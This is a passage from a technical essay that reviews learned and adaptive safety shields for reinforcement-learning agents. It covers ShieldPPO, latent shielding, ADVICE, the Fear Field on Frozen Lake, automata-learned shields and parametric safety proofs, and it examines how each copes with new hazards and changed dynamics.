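A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more fatal moves through. Kenton and colleagues treat time-outs as harmless failures and argue that, in practice, avoiding catastrophes matters much more than solving most grids. That may be true for a robot that can wait safely, but a blocker that stops a car on a motorway could cause an accident.

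### When the fatal action comes too early

In the grids, a catastrophe happens in the same step as the action that causes it. The researchers also used CoinRun, a platform game in which a jump can take about five steps to land in lava. The character can't change course in mid-air, so the take-off determines where it lands.

OATML reports that an ensemble of five PPO agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun. The group thinks dangers that unfold over several steps are harder to generalise about. It also suspects that the ensemble made matters worse by choosing inconsistent actions from one step to the next. For example, one action may suit a long jump and the next a short one. Such inconsistency does little harm on a grid without momentum.

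A blocker would have a related problem. If its training labels mark only the last action before each catastrophe, the character is already in mid-air at that point. The blocker could learn to reject every action above the lava, when none can save the character, and still allow the jump. Labelling the last five actions as dangerous would include the jump, but if the jump were shorter, it would also include harmless steps on the ground before it. A computed shield avoids the problem by working backwards from the unsafe states, but it needs a model.

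The researchers then tested whether the five agents' value estimates could predict a catastrophe in time for a human to intervene. One predictor used only the average of the estimates, and another also used their standard deviation, which measures how much the agents disagree. They tested both on 1,000 unseen levels. Including disagreement improved the predictions when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the catastrophe was one step away. It helped less with 200 training levels or when the predictor had to look ten steps ahead. Predicting one step ahead was much easier overall, but in CoinRun a warning one step before landing is useless because the character is already in the air.

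Late warnings are still a problem for robot arms. *SafeLoop* (2026) compares its method with an earlier detector, SAFE. SAFE predicts hazards to the robot's body well, but its risk score often rises only after the robot has dropped an object. SafeLoop forecasts both bodily hazards and hazards such as dropped objects, and moves the arm back to a recorded earlier position when the risk is high. This requires that the arm can still retrace its movement, so the method would not save a CoinRun character in mid-jump.

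### A shield that only remembers

The simplest learned shield records past accidents and makes no predictions about new ones. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, ShieldPPO stores every catastrophic state-action pair in a table, blocks those pairs from then on, and permits all others. It therefore never blocks a safe action if its records are correct, and the agent never repeats an accident in exactly the same state.

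The test environment was LavaGrid, which is based on MiniGrid. The walls, start and goal stay in the same places, but the lava is redrawn for each episode, and about 94% of episodes have none. The probability that a tile contains lava rises exponentially along the best route to the goal. A lava tile has a 94% chance of being red, a 5% chance of being blue and a 1% chance of being purple. There are about 2 × 10^25 possible arrangements, the number that 42 tiles with four possibilities each would give.

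The agent receives a code for the current arrangement of lava but can't see the lava itself. All very rare arrangements share one code. The researchers did this to prevent generalisation. In their comparison with driving, lava on one tile could stand for a dog running into the road and lava on the next for a patch of ice, so the agent should learn nothing about one tile from an accident on the other.

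Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for entering lava. The researchers ran each algorithm five times. ShieldPPO was the only one that converged quickly to the best policy. Ordinary PPO mostly learned not to move, possibly because repeated accidents taught it to expect too large a penalty for moving. Two versions of WCSAC, an algorithm that limits risk, also almost never moved, and they were the only ones with a lower accident rate than ShieldPPO. Every algorithm except ShieldPPO repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes.

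Ten agents sharing the table reached the best policy about ten times faster than when each had its own, and they had fewer accidents as a group. In another test, the goal could be in any of three corners and every tile had a 0.5% chance of containing lava. ShieldPPO found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average, while agents trained with each of the other algorithms ended up standing still.

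These results measure learning over a long series of episodes. The study had no separate set of test layouts, and a table could not have protected the agent on unseen layouts. If a new hazard creates a fatal state-action pair that isn't in the table, the shield allows it, and the agent enters the hazard at least once if its policy chooses that action.

There can be many such first accidents. On a five-by-five grid without walls, there are 80 ways to place an agent next to a single lava cell, and the goal can be in any of the other 23 cells. A table that treats each complete map as a separate state would need 80 × 23 = 1,840 accidents to cover them all. A network that has learned what lava looks like could cover them after far fewer. If the table stored only the agent's coordinates and action, one accident would protect the agent wherever the goal was, but the table would be outdated as a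 shield as soon as the lava moved.

The researchers suggest combining a table, which prevents repeated accidents, with a network that generalises to unseen ones, but they tested only the table. They assumed that the agent learns which action caused each accident. In a case like the CoinRun jump, someone would have to trace the accident back to the action that caused it, for example by running the simulator in reverse or investigating the accident as aviation authorities investigate crashes.

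Language models can also learn from accidents by turning warnings into written rules. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a model makes three attempts at a task, receives signals that indicate only danger or no danger, and then reflects on what went wrong. After three of these rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a median of zero warnings in all five environments, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so in four. Unlike a table entry, a rule such as "keep off the lava" could apply to cells where no accident has happened, but the model still needs a warning before it can write the rule.

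### Looking ahead in a learned model

A shield can avoid some late warnings by predicting what happens after an action. He, León and Belardinelli call this latent shielding in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021). The agent learns a world model, a neural network that compresses its observations into a short description and predicts how each action will change that description. Another network predicts whether a described state breaks the safety rule.

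Before each move on a grid, the shield simulates 20 possible two-step futures. If the share containing a violation exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions, and if none seems safe, it picks an action at random. With a threshold of 0.15, it rejects an action when at least four of the 20 futures are unsafe.

The lookahead has to be long enough to detect danger while the agent can still avoid it. Two steps are enough on a grid where the agent moves one cell at a time and can stop. For a car that had to brake before a cliff, He and colleagues used six steps. By the same logic, a two-step lookahead would miss the lava at the end of a CoinRun jump.

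He et al. trained agents from images of a grid with randomly placed targets and red unsafe cells. Some agents always had the same grid, and others had procedurally generated ones. The table shows the average number of violations per 500-step test episode, over five trained versions of each agent.

| Grid | No shield | Latent shield | Shield with access to the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
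| Procedurally generated | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |

On both types of grid, the unshielded agent committed about 7.5 times as many violations as the agent with the latent shield. But the agent with the latent shield still committed 15 times as many violations on generated grids as on the fixed one. The shield with access to the simulator looked ahead in the actual program instead of a learned imitation, and it prevented every violation. Its agent earned less on generated grids, with an average reward of 1,938 compared with 8,084 for the agent with the latent shield, possibly because the simulator-based shield was more restrictive.

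The comparison does not isolate the shield's effect, because the agents also trained differently. The agent with the latent shield received a penalty whenever it broke the rule or the shield intervened, so its policy may have become safer too. The shielded agent averaged 14,018 violations during training on generated grids, only slightly fewer than the unshielded agent's 15,309. Most of the benefit came after the world model had learned from these violations.

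An inaccurate world model can stop the agent from learning. If the model initially labels every state unsafe, the shield prevents the exploration that would correct the labels. He et al. therefore left the shield off for the first ten episodes on the grids, then used it in every third episode, later in every second, and in every episode after the 30th.

### ADVICE and the wall of obstacles

Tables work badly for robots, whose sensors almost never give exactly the same readings twice. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) tested a learned shield called ADVICE on a simulated car with distance sensors. They compared it with a table that stored readings to one decimal place. With 32 readings between 0 and 1, this gives 11^32, or about 2 × 10^33, possible observations. The table blocked no actions during training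 in any of their tasks.

The ADVICE shield groups similar situations. The car first drives without a shield for 1,000 episodes. A neural network then learns to place the recorded state-action pairs on a plane so that fatal pairs lie close together and far from safe ones. To judge a new action, the shield finds the five nearest recorded pairs and, by default, allows the action if at least four of them are safe. Otherwise it picks the safe alternative with the highest Q-value, or allows the original action if it finds none.

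The shield adjusts the required number of safe neighbours, between three and five, according to the car's recent crashes, but it does not add new pairs to the plane. Suppose the car crashed in 4 of the last 25 episodes, a rate of 0.16. The standard deviation is √(0.16 × 0.84) ≈ 0.37, so the shield becomes stricter if the crash rate over the last three episodes exceeds 0.16 + 0.37 = 0.53. Two crashes in three episodes would be enough. Crashes caused by a hazard that the shield doesn't recognise can therefore make it more cautious in general, but it doesn't learn to avoid that particular hazard.

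Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a changed layout by training the shield with obstacles in random positions, then moving it to a task where six obstacles formed a fixed wall. The pre-trained shield cut safety violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes and did better than the other pre-trained methods, including the table. But the obstacles were the same kind, and training on random positions had prepared the shield for many arrangements. Moving a shield trained only on the wall to random obstacles would have been a harder test. The car's policy also keeps learning while ADVICE runs, so the result does not show how the shield would perform with a fixed policy.

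Bethell and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that the shield misjudges a new pair:

P(error) ≤ exp(−γ² / (2σ²))

Here γ is the smallest distance between a safe and a fatal pair in the recorded data, and σ is the standard deviation of random noise in the network's placement of new pairs. If γ is three times σ, the limit is about 1.1%. The proof assumes that, apart from this noise, the network places a new pair near recorded pairs of its own type. But it may place a pair involving a new kind of hazard anywhere, including among the safe pairs.

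### New places and new kinds

Whether a hazard counts as new depends on the shield's inputs. A blocker trained on images of red lava gets some signal from purple lava, although it might mistake the purple lava for floor. Such gaps in training are likely when a hazard is rare. If 1% of lava tiles are purple, an agent that encounters 100 lava tiles has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no purple ones. A new type of obstacle would be even harder for ADVICE to handle. The car has a separate set of 16 distance readings for each type of object, so the shield could not detect an obstacle type that lacked its own set.

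| Study | What changes after training | Type of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | positions of lava, goal and walls | known, in new places |
| He and colleagues | layout of the generated grids | known, in new places |
| *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* | no separate test; lava changes while the agent learns | new by design, since accidents on one tile teach nothing about others |
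| Bethell and colleagues | random obstacles become a fixed wall | known, in a new arrangement |

More recent tests of both types use robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *SafeDojo* (2026), robot arms learn from demonstrations with one set of obstacle layouts and are then tested on unseen ones, so the hazards are known but in new places. The test counts completed tasks and safely completed tasks separately, because a robot can follow its instructions and still hit an obstacle.

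*EnvTrap* (2026) tests whether a fixed learned guard can recognise kinds of hazard that are missing from its training data. GPT-5 proposed the new hazards without access to that data or to the researchers' hazard categories, to keep the researchers' own ideas out of them. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the robot opens the drawer. In another, an object stands in the path of a door. Each scene has a harmless twin with the same objects in safe positions, so a guard that raised the alarm whenever it saw a drawer would fail on the twin. Grid-world tests could likewise pair each new hazard with a similar-looking harmless tile.

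In all four studies in the table, the agent moves the same way in testing as in training. A blocker trained on ordinary floor has learned that a move is safe if the next cell is free. On ice that carries the agent two cells, it would allow a move towards lava two cells away, even if it recognised the lava perfectly. A world model trained on ordinary floor would predict the wrong landing place. Shields that keep estimating transition probabilities, such as the one by Brorholt and colleagues, address some of these errors.

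Safe behaviour may also transfer badly because safety requirements can make the best controller more sensitive to changes in the task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky and Slor, 2026) proves that this happens in many cases for a class of linear control problems. It measures sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the best controller per unit of change in the task. The lava world shows a similar effect on a small scale. When the bridge shifts by one cell, moving right from B2 changes from the best action to a fatal one. The proof doesn't cover grids or learned shields, but it suggests that more varied training alone may not close the gap.

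## Shields that update their model during operation

An adaptive shield corrects its safety model while the agent acts, using the differences between where it predicted the agent would land and where the agent actually lands. If a floor freezes, the agent starts landing in different places, and the shield can learn about the change from these errors alone. New lava is harder to detect because it doesn't change where the agent lands, so these errors give no warning before the agent enters it.

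### A lake that turns slippery

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) tested an adaptive shield on a modified version of Frozen Lake. The lake is a ten-by-ten grid with 16 holes, and a robot has to get from one corner to the opposite one. For the first 350 episodes, each action moves the robot one cell. Then the lake becomes slippery and each action moves it two cells in the same direction, until the last phase, when it moves one cell at a time again. Movement is never random. An episode ends when the robot falls into a hole, reaches the goal or has taken 100 steps.

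The robot learns by Q-learning throughout. Its shield uses a small neural network to predict how far each action will move it, then looks up the landing cell in a table of holes. Of the actions it considers safe, the shield picks the one with the highest Q-value. It updates as follows:

1. After each move, the shield compares the robot's actual cell with the predicted one.
2. If they differ, it collects 1,000 transitions and retrains the network on them. It repeats this until the predictions are correct.
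3. In the meantime, it forbids every cell whose distance from a hole is no greater than the prediction error. This wider forbidden zone is the Fear Field.
4. Once the predictions have been correct for 800 steps in a row, the zone shrinks back to the holes.

Suppose the robot tries to move right, towards a hole two cells away. The old network predicts that it will land next to the hole, so an ordinary shield allows the move and the robot slides in. If the robot has already slid once, a shield with a Fear Field has measured an error of one cell, and the field covers the cells directly above, below, left and right of each hole. The predicted landing cell is now forbidden, so the shield blocks the move even though its prediction is still wrong. This works for any change in movement as long as the prediction error never exceeds the width of the field, because whenever the robot would land in a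 hole, its predicted cell must lie within the field around that hole.

The first slide has no such protection because the zone still has zero width. In this test, the lake changed between episodes, so the first slide began in or near the starting corner and was a harmless warning if no hole was within reach. If the lake had changed mid-episode, the robot could have been next to a hole when it first slid.

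The wider zone could also cover up to 80 of the 100 cells, counting the sixteen holes and four neighbours for each, though it covers fewer if holes are close together or at the edge. After the lake became slippery, robots with a Fear Field took longer to settle on a new route because the zone blocked the one they had learned.

### How much the Fear Field helped

Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues ran 50 trials with each of three agents. The mean rate of unsafe states was 0.77192% without a shield, 0.0156% with the ordinary shield and 0.00179% with a Fear Field. In 60% of the trials with a Fear Field, the robot never fell into a hole. The researchers attribute the remaining falls to retrained networks that were still inaccurate.

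The ordinary shield also retrained its network after the change, so the ninefold difference between the two shielded agents comes from extra caution during the update. The test had no agent with a frozen shield, so it doesn't show how much retraining helped.

The unshielded agent's rate is harder to interpret, because falls during initial training could account for all of it. The percentages are probably shares of steps. They cannot be shares of episodes, because 0.00179% of the 35,000 episodes in 50 trials is less than one episode, and 20 trials had at least one fall. The unshielded agent performed badly for its first 150 episodes, long before the lake changed. If it fell into a hole in each of them, a rate of 0.77192% would correspond to about 19,400 steps per trial, or 28 per episode, which is plausible on a grid where the shortest route takes 18 moves. The fiftyfold difference between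 its rate and the ordinary shield's may therefore have little to do with the change. The comparison between the shielded agents doesn't have this problem, because they had no falls in the first phase.

In two of the 50 trials, the robot with a Fear Field never recovered after the lake returned to normal. It kept moving into an unsafe state, so it never collected the data it needed to retrain the network properly. If these two robots fell in every episode of the last phase, they would have had 300 falls between them. At the published average rate, all 50 trials combined would have had only about 63 falls, even if every episode had lasted the full 100 steps. Either the average excludes these two robots or they fell less often than the description suggests.

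The episode counts are inconsistent too. The paper gives 700 episodes per trial but describes phases of 350, 150 and 150, which add up to 650. Its results place the slippery phase between episodes 350 and 550, which would make that phase 200 episodes long and bring the total to 700.

The test changes only the robot's movement. The table of holes stays correct, and the robot's policy keeps learning and is penalized for blocked actions. The rates therefore don't show how a Fear Field would protect a fixed policy or how it would respond to a new hole.

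Odriozola Olalde, Zamalloa and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Towards robust shielded reinforcement learning through adaptive constraints and exploration*. The new title adds "exploration", which matches the 2023 paper's suggestion of a small amount of random movement when the robot cannot find a new route.

### Learning a model from recorded moves

The Fear Field as tested would work poorly on a floor where the agent sometimes slips, because the shield treated every difference between prediction and result as an error. If the agent had a 10% chance of slipping on each move, even a network that always predicted the most likely cell would have only about a 10^−37 chance of being right 800 times in a row, so the wider zone would practically never shrink. A shield for such floors needs to learn probabilities.

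In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues learned the whole model from recorded moves. They used 24 grids with pits, walls and slippery cells. At first, the shield allows every action. After every 1,000 episodes, a program builds a new model from all the moves recorded so far. It arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, merges branches whose continuations are statistically similar, and turns the frequencies into probabilities. The model includes only the type of ground and the directions in which a neighbouring cell is a pit, not the agent's coordinates, so data from one place also applies to similar places.

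The shield built from this model looks two steps ahead. It allows an action if that action's probability of avoiding the pits is at least 95% of the best available action's. During training, it treats untried actions as harmless, because otherwise the agent would never try them. For use after training, Tappler and colleagues propose treating untried actions as fatal.

The benefit depended on the grid. In the smallest grids, agents with and without a shield performed almost identically. In a larger grid with pits along a zigzag route, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest grids of this type, unshielded agents didn't reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. Where the pits lay further from the best route, learned shields barely affected rewards or violations. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge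 that the agent must experience some violations before the shield can learn to prevent them.

### Learning only the probabilities

The shield of Brorholt and colleagues is given the unsafe states and possible transitions, and learns only the transition probabilities. By default, it represents each unknown probability as an interval that narrows as data accumulate. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the user tolerates up to 20%. A pessimistic shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

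As with the latent shield, too much caution can prevent the exploration needed to correct the model. The agent therefore ignores the shield in 5% of training steps and picks a random action. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random actions to ones the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

One environment is the choice between two roads described earlier. In the others, an aircraft must avoid another whose altitude changes at random, an ant must pass a predator and may slip towards it, an agent must reach goals among sinkholes, and a spacecraft-like agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues trained an unshielded agent and one with an "oracle" shield, which used the true probabilities. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as the oracle shield.

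In the gravity well, shielding made the agent much safer but reduced its reward. The final unshielded policy earned an average reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With the oracle shield, the average reward was 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With the default adaptive shield, the average reward was 8.27 and 3.9% of episodes were unsafe.

By default, the program computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. More frequent updates were often no safer. The table shows the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, averaged over 100 runs.

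| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Ant | Sinkholes | Two roads | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |

With little data, a pessimistic shield may rate the first route the agent finds as the safest simply because the agent has tried it most, and then keep the agent on that route. Brorholt and colleagues describe this effect in the aircraft environment, and it may explain why early updates did harm there. Near the gravity well, frequent updates prevented violations, but the average reward fell to −2.32.

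### What old data hide

Neither study changed the environment after training had begun. Both methods keep all their old data, so they would adapt slowly to a change. Suppose the shield of Brorholt and colleagues has recorded an action 1,000 times, with 100 slips, when the probability of slipping rises from 0.1 to 0.3. After 100 more attempts with 30 slips, the observed frequency is 130 / 1,100, or about 0.12. The upper end of the shield's interval would be only about 0.13, so the interval would exclude the true probability of 0.3. The frequency would not reach 0.2 until the agent had repeated the action 1,000 times after the change. Discarding old data would speed up adaptation but leave the shield with less information when nothing has changed.

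A new hazard causes a more basic problem. In the earlier grid where C2 turns into lava, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues would still calculate a risk of 0 for moving east from B2, however accurately it estimated the chance of slipping into C2, because C2 isn't on its list of unsafe states. In the three-term limit, more data reduce the error in the transitions but not the term for new hazards.

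The method of Tappler and colleagues could learn about a new pit, because the recorded moves show when the agent falls into one. Their agent can also see a pit in a neighbouring cell before falling in. But the learned model can only follow recorded sequences of observations. If no pit was visible at the same point in any earlier episode, the model may have no state that matches what the agent now sees, and the published algorithm doesn't define what happens then.

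### Estimating hidden friction and mass

A robot on an unfamiliar surface needs a shield that adapts in fewer than 1,000 episodes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem using simulated robots that have to complete tasks such as reaching a target without hitting obstacles. Gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping vary between episodes, and the robot does not receive their values.

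Before training the policy, the researchers train a set of neural networks g₁ to g_k on a million recorded steps under varying conditions. A weighted sum of these networks predicts the next state:

predicted state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The networks then stay fixed. During an episode, the program only needs to calculate the weights b₁ to b_k that best fit the recent transitions, which is quick. The policy also receives these weights, so both the policy and the shield can adapt without further training.

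The shield lets the policy act freely while the robot is far enough from danger. Closer in, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and calculates a score:

score = predicted safety margin − 2LΓ

Γ estimates how large the prediction error could be, based on recent errors. L measures how strongly an error in position can affect the margin, and the factor 2 allows for errors about both the robot and its surroundings. The shield picks at random from the best-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score.

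Suppose the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, L is 1, and an action is predicted to leave the robot 0.10 units away. With Γ = 0.03, the score is 0.04 and the shield allows the action. If the surface changes and Γ rises to 0.06, the score falls to −0.02 and the shield rejects the action. Like the Fear Field, this shield keeps a greater distance from danger when its predictions are poor.

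Kwon and colleagues choose Γ by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit that new errors should rarely exceed. They set the permitted failure rate to 2%. At that rate, the basic version of the method sets Γ to the 98th smallest of 99 recorded errors, so it takes two large errors to raise Γ. They use an adaptive version designed for changing conditions.

Their theorem limits the long-run share of steps with a violation to

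δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the failure rate of the predictions and ε accounts for cases in which the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0, up to 20 in every 1,000 steps could still be violations. With ε = 0.05 the limit rises to 6.9%. The theorem assumes that at least 98% of prediction errors stay within Γ. Immediately after a sudden change, when Γ still reflects the old surface, this assumption is least likely to hold.

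Kwon and colleagues drew the hidden parameters from values between 0.3 and 1.7 for training, then tested on values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. Their method, which combines the shield with a training objective that discourages dangerous actions, consistently came close to the desired combination of high reward and few violations. Although the six comparison algorithms received the true hidden parameters, some of them also had few violations but earned less reward. Kwon and colleagues trained each method only three times. The robots came close enough to danger to trigger the full check in 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute than with the unshielded base algorithm.

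The parameters stayed the same within each episode, so the test measures how well the robot copes with a surface that is unfamiliar from the start, not what happens if it drives onto ice halfway through. The shield also needs to know or predict where the obstacles are, because better friction estimates won't help it avoid a new obstacle it has no information about.

### Starting with the worst case

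The methods described so far can start with a model that is too optimistic and correct it after an error. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* describes a shield that starts with cautious limits on unknown quantities and relaxes them as measurements come in. An expert proves in advance that the shield's rule is safe for every value within the limits. During operation, the program only has to insert the current limits into the rule.

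Consider a train that has to stop before a certain point. Its brakes provide a deceleration B, but an unknown downhill slope can reduce this by up to F. On a track with a constant slope, a train at speed v needs a stopping distance of at most

v² / (2(B − F))

At 20 m/s, with B = 1 m/s² and F = 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 400 metres. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s², the distance falls to 222 metres, and the shield can let the train accelerate for longer.

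Measurements contain noise, so each new limit has a small probability of being wrong. The program subtracts this probability from a safety budget. In most of the experiments, the budget was 10^−7 per episode, enough for ten updates with an error probability of 10^−8 each. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², a limit based on one measurement needs an extra margin of about 0.56 m/s² to keep the error probability that low. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the margin to 0.056 m/s². The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it has to decide without seeing their values, because otherwise it could pick only the measurements that made the track look flat.

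If the environment meets all the assumptions, the probability of any violation is at most the initial budget. The experiments compared an unshielded agent with two shielded ones, one that updated its limits and one that kept the initial limits. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | Crashes in training, unshielded | Crashes, either shield | Reward, unshielded | Reward, updated limits | Reward, initial limits |
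|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 110.7 | 0 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 102.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smoother tracks, high noise | 94.3 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 987.0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Both shields prevented every crash because the cautious initial limits were wide enough to include the true values. Updating the model therefore improved reward but not safety.

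The guarantee also requires that the unknown quantities stay constant while the agent learns about them. The program replaces a limit on a quantity only when it finds a tighter one. If rain weakened the train's brakes after the program had established that they were strong, the program would keep the outdated limit and could let the train accelerate for too long. The method can handle an environment that differs from the expected one from the start, but not every change during a run.

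### The interval before the update

After the environment changes, the agent acts for some time with a shield that is still wrong. How long this lasts depends on what triggers the update.

| Method | What leads to an update | Time until the update | Protection until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear Field | robot lands in an unexpected cell | 1,000 recorded steps | wider forbidden zone after the first error |
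| Model or probabilities learned from all past moves | fixed schedule | up to 1,000 episodes | outdated shield |
| Hidden-parameter shield | new transitions | within the episode | margin that grows with recent errors |
| Parametric safety proofs | new measurements | as soon as there are enough of them | initial limits, if they include the truth |

For the Fear Field, 1,000 steps means at least ten episodes, because no episode lasts more than 100 steps. With a fixed schedule, the wait for an update can be much longer. On the earlier route with an 11.1% chance of entering new lava, a fixed policy would have about 111 accidents in 1,000 episodes. If the shield updated every 1,000 episodes and the lava appeared just after an update, all of these accidents could happen before the next update, even if the shield could learn about the lava.

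Detection is fastest when movement is predictable. On the frozen lake, one slide of two cells proves that something has changed. On a floor where the agent already slips 10% of the time, one more slip proves nothing. Suppose the probability of slipping rises to 30%. Each slip is then three times as likely under the new probability as under the old one, and each normal move is 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78 times as likely. The average evidence per move, on a logarithmic scale, is

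0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln 0.78 ≈ 0.15

For the moves to be 100 times more likely under the new probability than under the old one, the total log-likelihood ratio has to reach ln 100, or about 4.6. This takes roughly 30 moves, and the agent may slip into a hazard during any of them. A shield that acted on less evidence would respond sooner but raise more false alarms.

These shields depend on the change affecting something the agent can measure before it reaches the hazard. Suppose lava appears in B4 and the agent approaches from the left on a normal floor. It lands in B1, B2 and B3 as predicted, so the prediction error is zero, the Fear Field has zero width, and the shield allows the move into B4. The agent also lands in B4 as predicted, so a Fear Field shield would learn nothing from the accident unless someone added B4 to its table of forbidden cells.

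The shield can stop the agent in time only if it has a sensor that detects lava from a distance or someone supplies the new layout. The robot in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* uses a sensor to find a bridge across a river at night. It can see the bridge only when it is close enough and its lamp is on, and until then the shield keeps it out of the river. The robot learns to approach the bank, switch on the lamp and follow the river until it finds the bridge. A similar shield would protect an agent from new lava if it forbade every cell that a sensor had not recently confirmed was safe. Without a working sensor, the agent would stay safe but get stuck, as the river robot did when the researchers switched off the part of the program that processes its observations.
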